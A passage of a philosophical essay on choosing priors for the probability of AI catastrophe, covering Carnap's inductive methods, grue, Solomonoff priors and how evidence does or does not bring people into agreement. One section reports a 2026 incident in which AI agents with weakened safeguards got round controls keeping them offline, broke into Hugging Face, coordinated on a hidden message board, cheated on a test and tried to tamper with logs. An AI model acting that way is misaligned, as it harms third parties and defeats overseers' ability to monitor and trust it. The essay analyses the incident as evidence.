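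The proof needs at least three kinds of outcome. If the only possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the count of one fixes the count of the other, so Johnson's postulate adds nothing. As Zabell explains, we then have to assume directly that the probability of an outcome is a linear function of its count.

Several well-known rules are special cases of the formula:

- With λ = 0, the probability is s/n, the observed frequency.
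- With λ = 2 and γ = 1/2, it is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Equal weight on structures gives the same result.
- With λ infinite, it stays at γ whatever happens. If γ is 1/2, this is the same as equal weight on states.

The observed-frequency rule (λ = 0) is attractive because it seems to need no prior. We appear to use it when we give a baseball player with a batting average of 0.3 a 30% chance of a hit. *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic* reports Carnap's reply that even here we mean an estimate of a frequency, not the frequency itself. The rule also produces far too extreme probabilities when there are few cases. After one harmless technology, it assigns zero probability to the next one causing a catastrophe. This violates regularity, so Carnap's conditions exclude the rule. He also required a method to approach the observed frequency as cases accumulate, which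 excludes an infinite λ. Every value in between meets his conditions.

### Ten dangerous technologies

Suppose humanity has developed ten technologies that looked capable of causing a catastrophe, and none did. The probability that the next one will is λγ/(10 + λ). The table also gives the result for 100 technologies:

| λ | γ | After 10 without a catastrophe | After 100 without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
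| 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 25% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1/10 | 1.7% | 0.20% |
| infinite | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |

Excluding the first and last rows, the highest probability after ten technologies is 15 times the lowest. After 100 technologies, all four probabilities are much lower, but the highest is 23 times the lowest.

Freitas-Groff's estimates from earlier technologies use this formula. Their Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior is the prior over the unknown chance that corresponds to λ = 1 and γ = 1/2. Changing λ and γ while keeping the same counts of inventions gives:

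| λ | γ | About 81 inventions | 9 categories | About 7 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.61% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 5.5% | 26% | 30% |
| 2 | 1/10 | 0.24% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The published range, in the first row, spans a factor of ten because of disagreement only about what counts as a threatening invention. The estimates in the first column all use the same count, but they differ by a factor of 23.

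Freitas-Groff suggests treating the published estimates as something like an upper bound. He expects them to be too high because they start from even odds and ignore other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. That is a good reason to lower γ. But keeping γ at 1/2 and raising λ to 10 gives estimates several times higher, so whether the published estimates are an upper bound also depends on λ.

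### Near misses

Suppose we sort the outcomes of technologies into harmless, near miss and catastrophe. Under Johnson's postulate, the probability that the next technology causes a catastrophe depends only on the number of past catastrophes and the total number of past technologies. It would be the same after ten harmless technologies as after ten that nearly killed everyone. Few people would accept this, since a near miss seems to be evidence of danger.

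In his last work on induction, published after his death, Carnap tried to deal with cases like this by adding measures of how similar two properties are, so that observing one can raise the probability of another that resembles it. This is an improvement, but we would have to decide how similar a near miss is to a catastrophe, and people who disagree about AI would probably disagree about that too.

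The statistician I. J. Good also objected that Johnson's postulate ignores how many kinds of outcome have occurred only once, although a record with many such outcomes is a reason to expect another new kind. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews later versions of the postulate for problems like sampling animal species, where nobody knows in advance how many kinds there are. Johnson didn't regard his postulate as universal. He thought a logician who proposes one should carefully specify the conditions under which it is useful.

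### The best λ for a given world

One way to choose λ is to ask which value would make the most accurate predictions. Suppose the outcome really occurs at a rate p, and we set γ at 1/2. The average squared distance between our probability and p after n cases is

[n × p(1 − p) + λ²(p − 1/2)²] / (n + λ)².

The first term in the brackets comes from luck in the sample, and the second from the prior's pull towards 1/2. The error is smallest when

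λ = p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)².

This optimal λ is the same for any number of cases, but it depends on how uniform the world is. If every technology is harmless, or every one is catastrophic, the best λ is 0 and we should trust the record completely. If exactly half are catastrophic, the best λ is infinite. The rule of succession is the best of these methods if about 21% or 79% of technologies cause a catastrophe. λ = 1 is best if the rate is about 15% or 85%, and λ = 10 is best if it is about 35% or 65%. If the true rate is 1%, the best λ is about 0.04.

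To use this result, we would have to know p, which is what we wanted to estimate. Carnap pointed out that for any two methods, each does better than the other in some possible worlds, so we can't avoid the problem by looking for a method that does well everywhere. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that for any method like Carnap's that a computer could carry out, there is a computable pattern that the method will never come to accept, however long the evidence fits it.

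Another idea is to use the record to update credences in different values of λ. Good recommended a similar approach, using a mixture of priors. With γ at 1/2, the probability of ten harmless technologies in a row is 17.6% if λ = 1, 9.1% if λ = 2 and 1.1% if λ = 10. After observing such a run, someone who started with equal credence in these three values would have credences of about 63%, 33% and 4%, and would give the next technology a 6.6% probability of causing a catastrophe.

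This is a reasonable way to use the evidence, but instead of choosing λ we now have to choose a prior over λ, which means deciding which values to include and how much credence each gets at the start. If we add λ = 0.1 to the list and again begin with equal credences, the 6.6% falls to 2.9%.

### A method as an instrument

When Carnap published the continuum in 1952, he didn't think that logic had to determine a single value of λ. He called an inductive method an instrument for forming a picture of the world and expectations about the future, and said that a person dissatisfied with it may change it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile".

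Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, traces this attitude to Carnap's earlier principle of tolerance, which holds that adopting a system of logic is a practical decision. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, compares Carnap to an engineer who looks for a design good enough for its purpose, without assuming that there is a correct one.

The comparison with tools works well for someone who makes many predictions and soon learns how they turn out. A weather forecaster who finds, after a year of using λ = 10, that her estimates react too slowly to new data can switch to λ = 2. Someone estimating the chance of human extinction can't test a value of λ this way.

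Carnap later moved towards a more principled approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still allowed people to choose a method in light of experience, but thought it better to choose based on the theoretical framework they had already adopted. But in 1966 he still described the rules for assigning numbers to our guesses as tentative and "liable to be replaced later by other rules".

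Carnap also never relied on the unrestricted principle of indifference. He wrote in 1950 that it leads to contradictions and that "we have to give it up". Bertrand's chord paradox is no objection to his system, because he applied symmetry only to individual objects, and only after choosing a language to describe them. The drawback is that his results depend on the language he chose.

### Green and grue

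In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example of this dependence. We can pick a future date and call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before that date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We will expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green if we apply the λ formula to "green", but blue if we apply it to "grue".

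The same trick works with technologies. Let's call a technology "presafe" if it came before AGI and was harmless, or if it is AGI and causes a catastrophe. Ten harmless technologies in the past were then also ten presafe ones. If the next technology is AGI, the rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance that it will be harmless when we apply the rule to "harmless", but an 11/12 chance that it will cause a catastrophe when we apply it to "presafe".

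Carnap suggested distinguishing properties that only describe a thing, such as being green, from mixed properties, which also refer to a time or place. This would let us reject "presafe" as mixed. Goodman answered that the distinction depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would define "green" in terms of those words and a date, and would consider green the mixed property.

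Groves separates two versions of the objection. The first is that Carnap's system can't represent the view that we should project green and not grue into the future. Groves answers that it can, since we can build that assumption into the system. The second is that the system can't justify the assumption. Groves replies that nobody else has justified it either, and that Carnap never set out to. That is a fair defence of Carnap, but the system still gives us no reason for a particular prior about AI.

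People disagree about which property of past technologies to project to AI, though they don't use words like "presafe". All ten technologies in the record were also tools that couldn't make plans of their own, so the record fits both descriptions equally well. Someone who thinks they were harmless because they were tools won't expect the record to extend to AI systems that make plans.

Language also matters through the number of outcomes it distinguishes. If we give equal weight to all structures and there are k kinds of outcome, the probability that the next case is of a given kind is

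(number of past cases of that kind + 1) / (n + k).

With two possible outcomes, the probability of catastrophe after ten harmless technologies is 1/12, or 8.3%. If we divide catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, each has a probability of 1/13, for a total of 15%. Someone who instead chooses λ and γ for catastrophe as a whole, and keeps them fixed, can subdivide catastrophe without changing its total probability, but they will need some other reason for choosing those values.

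### Huemer's case for the rule of succession

The most developed argument for one point on the continuum is Huemer's. It uses his restriction of the principle of indifference to the variables that explain the others. A process has some objective chance of producing an outcome, and this chance explains the sequence of results. We should therefore be indifferent about the chance, and not about the possible sequences. If c is the chance that a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe, then after n harmless technologies the probability of a catastrophe from the next one is

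∫₀¹ c(1 − c)ⁿ dc / ∫₀¹ (1 − c)ⁿ dc = 1/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession for a record with no catastrophes. Huemer's argument has an advantage over simply preferring structures to states, because it gives a reason for the preference that applies beyond this example. If someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green ones and switches a lamp on only when the marble is red, we should be indifferent among the three colors. It then seems right that the lamp has a 1/3 chance of being on, rather than 1/2.

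Huemer's argument assumes that objective chances exist and that the laws that set them govern what happens. Some philosophers, following David Hume, hold that laws only summarise what happens. On their view the individual events explain the laws, so Huemer's restriction requires us to treat every sequence of events as equally probable, and no amount of evidence changes our expectations. After seeing ten harmless technologies, two people who follow the same principle could therefore give different probabilities that the next one causes a catastrophe, 8.3% if they think laws govern events and 50% if they think laws only summarise them. Huemer treats the 50% result as a reason to reject the Humean view, since that view makes learning from experience impossible.

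Huemer also doubts the rule of succession itself, because a uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact value of the chance, so no amount of evidence could convince us that an outcome is impossible. He considers a prior that assigns 1/4 to the outcome being necessary, 1/4 to its being impossible, and spreads the remaining 1/2 uniformly over the chances in between. After ten harmless technologies, this prior puts the probability of a catastrophe from the next at 1/78, or 1.3%, instead of the 8.3% that follows from the uniform prior. Huemer isn't satisfied with it either, because a single observation raises the probability that the next case will be the same to 83%, and he suggests further corrections.

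Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, objects that the argument assumes a chance that stays the same over time, which a sceptic about induction would question. Huemer answers that even if we give a stable chance a low prior, enough evidence will always lead us to expect more of the same. Suppose we give a stable chance a prior of only 1%, and otherwise treat each technology as an independent coin toss. Ten harmless technologies in a row are 93 times as likely with a stable but unknown chance as with coin tosses, so our credence in a stable chance rises to 48%.

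But Smithson points out that this works only because the alternative is coin tosses. The alternative could instead be that the chance has been stable until now but the next technology is certain to cause a catastrophe. This hypothesis predicts the record exactly as well as a stable chance does, so the record isn't evidence for one over the other. If these are the only two hypotheses and they have equal priors, the probability that the next technology causes a catastrophe is 54%, and it stays above 50% however long the record gets.

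Most of us would call that hypothesis contrived, and it would be strange to give it as much credence as a stable chance. But the dispute about AI is over a less extreme version of it. Someone who fears AI may accept that earlier technologies carried a low and stable risk, and hold that AI carries a much higher one. We can't reject that view just by pointing to the record of earlier technologies, since it implies the same record as the view that AI's risk is also low.

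Pierre-Simon Laplace recognised the limits of the rule when he applied it to the sunrise. He assumed that history was 5,000 years long and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what makes it rise. Norton discusses the same example. If probabilities need background facts to support them, the 8.3% for the eleventh technology is spuriously precise.

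A separate argument for the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, or λ = 1, is that it follows from a rule by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. The rule gives consistent results whether we describe the unknown rate as a chance, as odds or in some other way, so it avoids the problem with the cube factory. However, it gives a different prior if we plan to count cases until the outcome first occurs, instead of fixing the number of cases in advance. Since extinction would end the count, it isn't obvious which plan better describes the history of technology.

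### What the continuum proves

Every method on the continuum with a finite λ above 0 and a γ strictly between 0 and 1 obeys the laws of probability. Each is also regular and exchangeable, satisfies Johnson's postulate, and approaches the observed frequency in the long run. Since these methods disagree, the requirements don't select a prior.

They don't even narrow the range. After n cases without a catastrophe, we can reach any credence q strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing a γ above q and setting

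λ = nq / (γ − q).

For ten harmless technologies and γ = 1/2, a λ of 0.05 gives 0.25% and a λ of 3.2 gives 12%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament spans the same range. The experts were forecasting extinction by 2100, not the effect of the next dangerous technology, but the comparison shows how little the axioms would constrain them. Dropping the single γ would also be consistent with the axioms, and the statistician Peter Walley did this in a version of the formula that gives an interval.

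This result concerns a particular list of requirements and doesn't rule out further reasons to favour one prior. Similarly, mathematicians showed that Euclid's other axioms don't settle whether his axiom about parallel lines is true, but physicists could still investigate the geometry of actual space.

In some fields people have good reasons for choosing a particular λ. An actuary with records from hundreds of towns can see how much death rates vary between them. If the towns are much alike, a new town's rate is probably close to the average, so the actuary should use a high λ and set γ at that average. If they vary widely, the new town's own record should count for more. Zabell notes that some nineteenth-century defenders of the uniform prior, such as the economist Francis Edgeworth, similarly came to rely on experience. To set λ and γ this way for dangerous technologies, we would need records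 from many civilisations, including some that didn't survive.

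## When evidence does not remove the influence of the prior

Two people who choose different values of λ in Carnap's formula will make almost the same predictions once they have seen enough cases. If evidence about AI worked the same way, it would hardly matter that base rates and symmetry do not fix the prior.

### How opinions converge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that shared evidence should bring two people's predictions together under certain conditions. Suppose two people see the same evidence, update by Bayes' rule, and give zero probability to exactly the same events. Each should then be certain that their predictions about all future evidence will converge if the evidence keeps coming forever.

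Credences of 0.01% and 90% in AI catastrophe are compatible with the condition about zeros, but Andreessen's 0% isn't compatible with either. The harder problem is that the theorem has no deadline. The speed of agreement depends on how differently the rival hypotheses predict the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, and 60% is the truth. Each toss then adds on average

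0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it takes about 230 tosses to reach a ratio of 100. If both hypotheses gave heads the same chance, the sum would be zero and we could toss the coin forever without learning which was true.

For people to agree soon, then, they need evidence that their hypotheses predict differently, and plenty of it. It also helps if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. When they do, they all multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio:

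| Prior | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 | After a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 9.2% | 50% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

A likelihood ratio of 1.2 barely changes anyone's probability. A ratio of 100 changes everyone's considerably, but it also widens the gap between the first two people from 9 percentage points to about 41. Their probabilities become close only when the evidence is strong enough to push both near 100%, or near 0% if it points the other way.

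Weak evidence can add up. Twenty-six independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined likelihood ratio of more than 100. But independence is hard to satisfy. Twenty-six news stories about the same misbehaving AI system may provide little more evidence than one story.

People who disagree about AI catastrophe could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which column describes our evidence.

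### Years without a catastrophe

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that we cannot get far from a ratio of 1. It calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical, for two reasons.

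First, another year without a catastrophe fits equally well with lasting safety and with a later catastrophe. If two theories predict everything that has happened so far, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and each person's posterior equals their prior. The essay calls this "evidential screening" and argues that even a thousand years of safe AI would not remove the influence of the priors.

How strongly years without a catastrophe count against pessimism depends on what the pessimist believes. Someone who thinks AI carries a constant 1% risk of catastrophe per year should give humanity only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years, so a thousand safe years would be overwhelming evidence against this view. Even a short safe record is some evidence against a high constant risk. At 10% a year, the chance of surviving four years is 66%, so four safe years favour no risk at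 all by a ratio of 1.5.

But few people who fear AI think the risk is constant. Most expect the danger to come with systems far more capable than today's. On that view we should have seen no catastrophe yet, so the essay is right that the years without one are almost no evidence about the risk. Smithson made the same point against Huemer about the record of harmless technologies.

The essay's second reason is that one event can move two people's risk estimates in opposite directions. In its example, a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who worries that AI systems are advancing faster than our ability to control them will raise their estimate, while someone who expects governments to act after a scare may lower theirs. Each new event may then widen the disagreement.

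The essay treats the gap between the two people as a random walk that moves one step up or down with each piece of evidence. Suppose their odds differ by a factor of 100 and each piece multiplies or divides this factor by 1.2. If all the evidence narrows the gap, they need about 25 pieces to agree. If a share p of it widens the gap, the average wait is 1/(1 − 2p) times as long. That is 126 pieces when p is 40%, and about 1,260 when p is 49%. When half or more of the evidence widens the gap, the average wait is infinite.

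### Shorter programs get more weight

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the best-known candidate for a prior that would let an ideal reasoner avoid these problems. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that fits the evidence and more weight to simpler ones, with simplicity measured by the length of computer programs.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of 9s, so a short program can print it by repeating a single instruction. The other is random, and a program that prints it has to contain all of its digits. The complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

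K(x) = the smallest length(p) for which U(p) = x.

Here U is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. We can think of it as a programming language. A hypothesis h gets a prior weight of 2^(−K(h)), so each additional bit of K(h) halves the weight. Every hypothesis that a computer can represent gets a weight above zero.

The formula contains U, and different languages give different lengths. The invariance theorem limits this difference. If we can write a program that translates one language, U, into another, V, and a second one that translates back, and neither needs more than c bits, then for every x

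|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The limit c depends on the two languages but not on x, so researchers in the field usually regard the choice of language as unimportant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they prove theorems that are true for every universal machine and treat any numerical probability as correct only up to a constant factor.

That convention suits theorems about endless sequences of data, but we want a single credence, and a constant factor can change it completely. Suppose one theory of AI's future gives catastrophe a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%. If the first theory's program is ten bits shorter, which is barely more than it takes to store a single letter, that theory gets 1,024 times the weight of the second, and the overall probability of catastrophe is 89.9%. In a language where the second theory's program is ten bits shorter, the overall probability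 is 1.1%. Even a one-bit advantage gives 60% in one language and 31% in the other.

More extreme choices are possible. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string of symbols, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a related result for groups of strings. For any eight strings, some universal machine gives them together at least 99% of the prior weight.

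Rathmanner and Hutter consider such machines pathological because a designer would have to build in the bias deliberately. They propose using only "natural" machines. A machine might count as natural if a short program can translate its language into that of an agreed reference machine. But researchers haven't agreed on a reference machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

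We also cannot avoid the choice by averaging over languages. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that averages that include every universal machine form the same class of priors as the single machines do. Similarly, when we averaged over values of λ, we had to choose a prior over λ instead.

### What the essay proves and what it assumes

*Unprecedented Catastrophes* applies this mathematics to two well-known views of AI. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AGI is an asteroid heading for Earth. The essay treats the two views as programming languages that give short descriptions to different futures.

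It then proves that if the evidence hardly distinguishes high-risk theories from low-risk ones, and if changing the language reverses which group is simpler, then two ideal reasoners can differ by almost the whole distance between the groups' probabilities. The calculation with 90% and 1% is a simple case. If each language favours its own group by d bits, the difference is

(0.90 − 0.01) × (1 − 2/(1 + 2^d)).

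This reasoning is sound, but both conditions are assumptions about AI that the essay doesn't establish. It says only that a disaster caused by deceptive AI is "perhaps" short to describe in one language and long in the other. It also says that neither Bostrom's view nor Yudkowsky's is a formal language. No one has written either view as a program, so we don't know whether d is ten bits, one or zero.

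The essay also argues that the two views use such different basic concepts that translating between them must take a very long program. That would show only that a large disagreement is possible, because the invariance theorem sets a maximum for it. Two languages that are hard to translate between could still rank the theories of AI in the same order.

The random walk fits badly with the rest of the argument. The essay supposes that its reasoners use universal priors. Any two universal priors differ by at most a constant factor, so they give zero probability to the same events. Such reasoners therefore meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Their odds can't drift apart without limit, and they should expect to agree eventually. The essay cites Nielsen and Stewart's result that rational people can become permanently polarised when each rules out what the other considers possible. This may well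 describe some people, but a universal prior doesn't rule out any theory that a computer can represent.

Even so, eventual agreement may come too late to help us. If the shortest translation programs are each 1,000 bits long, the two reasoners' odds could differ by a factor of up to 2^2,000. The theorem does not rule out an AI catastrophe before there is enough evidence to overcome such a difference.

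The essay also discusses a problem with defining the event as a permanent loss of control. No finite record can show that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover the day after the record ends. Any program that classifies simulated futures after a finite time will therefore misclassify some of them, and two people's programs may misclassify different ones. The essay attempts a proof that their best programs must differ, but this remains a conjecture. For most purposes we can avoid the problem by asking whether humans will have lost control for, say, 500 years, and it does not arise if the event is extinction by 2100.

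### Knowledge from outside AI

The essay's commenters mainly object that it considers too little evidence. One imagines intelligent aliens who see a moon-sized object heading for their planet, which has never suffered a large impact. They can still work out what will happen from physics and geology. The commenter argues that we likewise know a great deal about algorithms, politics and economics, and that people who disagree about AI catastrophe often appeal to this knowledge. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could therefore settle the dispute without depending on the prior, and could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence to see how they fared.

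The essay's author replied that the aliens already agree on how collisions work, whereas people dispute the mechanism by which AI would lead to catastrophe or safety. Evidence that both theories predict equally well can't help us choose between them, however much of it we have. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the observations needed to distinguish them.

The commenter's argument about ideal reasoners is more convincing. The quiet years may not distinguish the theories, but other evidence could. A theory that training reliably produces deceptive systems and a theory that it rarely does both make predictions about experiments with today's systems. Either theory can be modified to fit whatever the experiments show, but each modification makes its program longer and so lowers its weight under the universal prior. The author's reply assumes that both theories fit all the evidence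 without any added length, which is the point in dispute.

Rathmanner and Hutter support the commenter on this. They say that the choice of machine matters only when there is little data, and that a reasoner who includes all of existing science as data would make much the same predictions on any machine. But another result in their treatise makes this less reassuring. It puts a limit on the total error that a reasoner with the universal prior should expect to make in future, after seeing n observations x:

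expected future error ≤ (K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant.

The important term, K(μ|x), is the number of bits needed to describe the true process μ to someone who already has the data x. If a complicated picture repeats, describing it takes about a million bits the first time and hardly any after that. But if the future is very different from the past, the old data save few bits, and the limit on error stays almost as high as at the start. People who disagree about AI largely disagree about which of these situations we are in. The limit also applies to total error over an endless series of predictions, so a reasoner could stay within it and still be badly wrong about AI catastrophe, which is a single prediction.

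Actual people are much further from agreement than ideal reasoners would be. We can't simulate civilisations, and describing how AI might cause a catastrophe doesn't establish how likely one is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores possible pathways to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but warns that the scores have no calibrated link to its probability. Establishing that link would take an explicit probabilistic model and evidence to support it. The commenter may be right that our existing knowledge supports a likelihood ratio of 100 in one direction or the other, but nobody has yet derived it in a way the other side accepts.

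### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident is similar enough to the essay's example to test the essay's claim about opposite reactions.

OpenAI had been measuring how well several models, with some of their safeguards reduced, could attack computer systems. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes how the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, found exposed Hugging Face credentials and combined these with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

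Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, even trying to tamper with logs.

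Some people became much more worried after the break-in. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who works for an AI safety organisation says they had previously put p(doom) at 5–15%, mostly by feel. They now regard a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, though they still think it more likely than not that something will avert it. They also see hope in the incident, because it "might well be the jolt society needs".

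Others thought the attack showed less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, points out that OpenAI had turned off protections that might have stopped it, and that the agents were cheating on a test they were given instead of pursuing an aim of their own. Marcus still considers it a wake-up call. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more dismissive. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he says that OpenAI advertises how dangerous its technology is to show how powerful it is.

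In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander reports that Cowen apparently took some comfort from how little damage the agents did. Alexander compares this to deciding that cancer isn't so bad because the first symptom is a mild cough. If early incidents would be mild whether or not a catastrophe lies ahead, their mildness has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Alexander is right if the pessimists did expect the first incidents to be mild.

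The same post describes an estimate that moved the other way. A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Alexander reckons the letter raised forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points. Kokotajlo was responding to the letter, not the break-in, but someone who expected a break-in to lead to such letters could have become more optimistic as soon as they heard about the break-in.

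Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 10% credence in AI catastrophe this century. Ana thinks such a break-in is a symptom of systems nobody can control. She gives it a 60% chance if catastrophe lies ahead and 20% if it doesn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, so the break-in raises her credence to 25%. Ben thinks that if humanity avoids catastrophe, it will probably be because an early scare made governments act. He gives the break-in a 30% chance if catastrophe lies ahead and 60% if it doesn't. His likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the break-in lowers his credence to 5.3%.

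Ana and Ben had the same prior for catastrophe, learned the same fact, and followed Bayes' rule. They still disagree because "catastrophe" covers many possible histories, and they had given those histories different weights before July. Their disagreement isn't permanent, because Ben's ratio depends on governments acting after a scare. If governments do nothing, he will have to reconsider.

How far someone can move also depends on how surprised they were. By Bayes' rule,

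P(catastrophe, given the event) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(event).

If someone had a 10% credence in catastrophe and was 90% sure that something like the break-in would happen, seeing it happen can't raise their credence above 11.1%. Alexander found it hard to understand people who changed their minds over something so predictable, and wrote that Yudkowsky tends to answer questions about such events by saying that he has imagined them many times. Someone who expected the break-in may be very worried and still barely update, while someone who thought it almost impossible could reasonably end up with a far higher credence than before. How much one person changes their mind is therefore a poor guide to how strong the evidence is for anyone else.

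### Records that only survivors read

Evidence about extinction is also limited because no population can find its own extinction in its past. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face a 50% risk of extinction per century. After three centuries, about 125 still have inhabitants, and none of these populations has an extinction in its past. A historian on one of these planets who estimated the risk by counting past extinctions would get zero. The count would also be zero if the risk were 1% or 90%, so among survivors it always understates a real risk. In 2010 Milan Ćirković and colleagues named this effect the "anthropic shadow".

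There is disagreement about whether to correct for survivorship bias when using humanity's record as evidence. If each of Freitas-Groff's nine categories of threatening inventions had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving them all. If each had carried a 1% risk, the chance would have been 91%. If our survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower risk by a factor of about 91, and someone who began with equal credence in the two would now give the higher risk only 1.1%. But one could argue that we were bound to find that we had survived, since otherwise we wouldn't be here to check. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and credence in the higher risk stays at 50%.

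Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that unobservable histories do not bias our estimates in this way. In a familiar example, a prisoner is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. He can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival was much more probable if they did. It doesn't matter that he could not have observed his own death. On this view, the historian's mistake was to treat a count of zero as a risk of zero. Someone who combines a prior with the probability of surviving needs no further correction.

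The dispute matters less for AI than one might expect from the factor of 91. Those inventions are evidence about AI only if AI belongs in the same reference class. Also, people could survive a permanent loss of control to AI and observe that it had happened, so the blind spot covers only some AI catastrophes.

### Agreeing beforehand what an event would show

*Unprecedented Catastrophes* ends by proposing that people who disagree look for precursors, events that would have to come before a catastrophe and that everyone could recognise. Its examples are an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own and, for pandemics, sustained transmission of a new disease between humans. The two sides would agree in advance on what each event would show.

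The mathematics of a true precursor is simple. If a catastrophe can't happen without it, then

P(catastrophe, given the precursor) = P(catastrophe) / P(precursor).

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe by 2040 a probability of 1% and the precursor 10%, while another gives them 20% and 40%. If the precursor occurs, their probabilities of catastrophe rise to 10% and 50%. If 2040 arrives without the precursor, both know that there has been no catastrophe.

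The essay warns that people who agree a precursor is necessary must also agree on which direction it should move them. This worry is unfounded for a strictly necessary precursor, because updating on it means dividing the prior by P(precursor), which can never lower a credence. The way the precursor arrives might still lower it. For example, if the illicit computing turned up early, in the hands of a clumsy system that the authorities easily shut down, those details could be reassuring.

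The warning does apply to events that need not happen before a catastrophe, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Ana and Ben could have settled several questions in advance. One is whether tests with the safeguards off should count, since Marcus gives the incident less weight for that reason. They might also have agreed to be more worried the longer a company took to notice a break-in. In this case, the company noticed six days after the last attack. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", has promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. Ben could commit to raising his estimate if a similar break-in happens after those changes, or if no government has passed binding rules within a year.

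Promises like these are easy to make, and they would stop people from later choosing an interpretation that suits what they already believed. The promises would not make people agree on how large an update should be. If Ana thinks a second break-in is ten times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, and Ben thinks it is twice as likely, a second break-in would at least move them both toward expecting doom.

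The people hardest to include are those who expect no warning. Alexander thinks a real superintelligence would understand how people respond to warning shots and try to avoid giving any. Someone who agrees can't accept that every catastrophe has a visible precursor, but may accept that most do. Suppose they think 30% of catastrophes would come without the illicit computing, and that there is a 90% chance it would never be seen in a safe world. If the agreed date arrives with neither the precursor nor a catastrophe, their odds that a catastrophe is still coming should fall to a third of what they were, or further if they expected some catastrophes to have happened by then.

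## What to believe and do when many priors are admissible

A prior is admissible if it violates none of the rationality requirements under discussion. Carnap's requirements admit widely different priors, and evidence that would make them agree may come too late. People still have to believe something about AI catastrophe, and governments have to decide what to do about it.

### One right credence or several

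The philosopher Roger White defends uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to a claim. There may be one right credence in AI catastrophe even if nobody can prove what it is.

In 2005 White argued that if the same evidence can make more than one credence rational, belief is arbitrary. If a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5% to extinction by 2100 but thinks 10% would be equally rational given the same evidence, they seem to have no reason to stay at 0.5%. They might as well have taken a pill that gave them one of the two credences at random.

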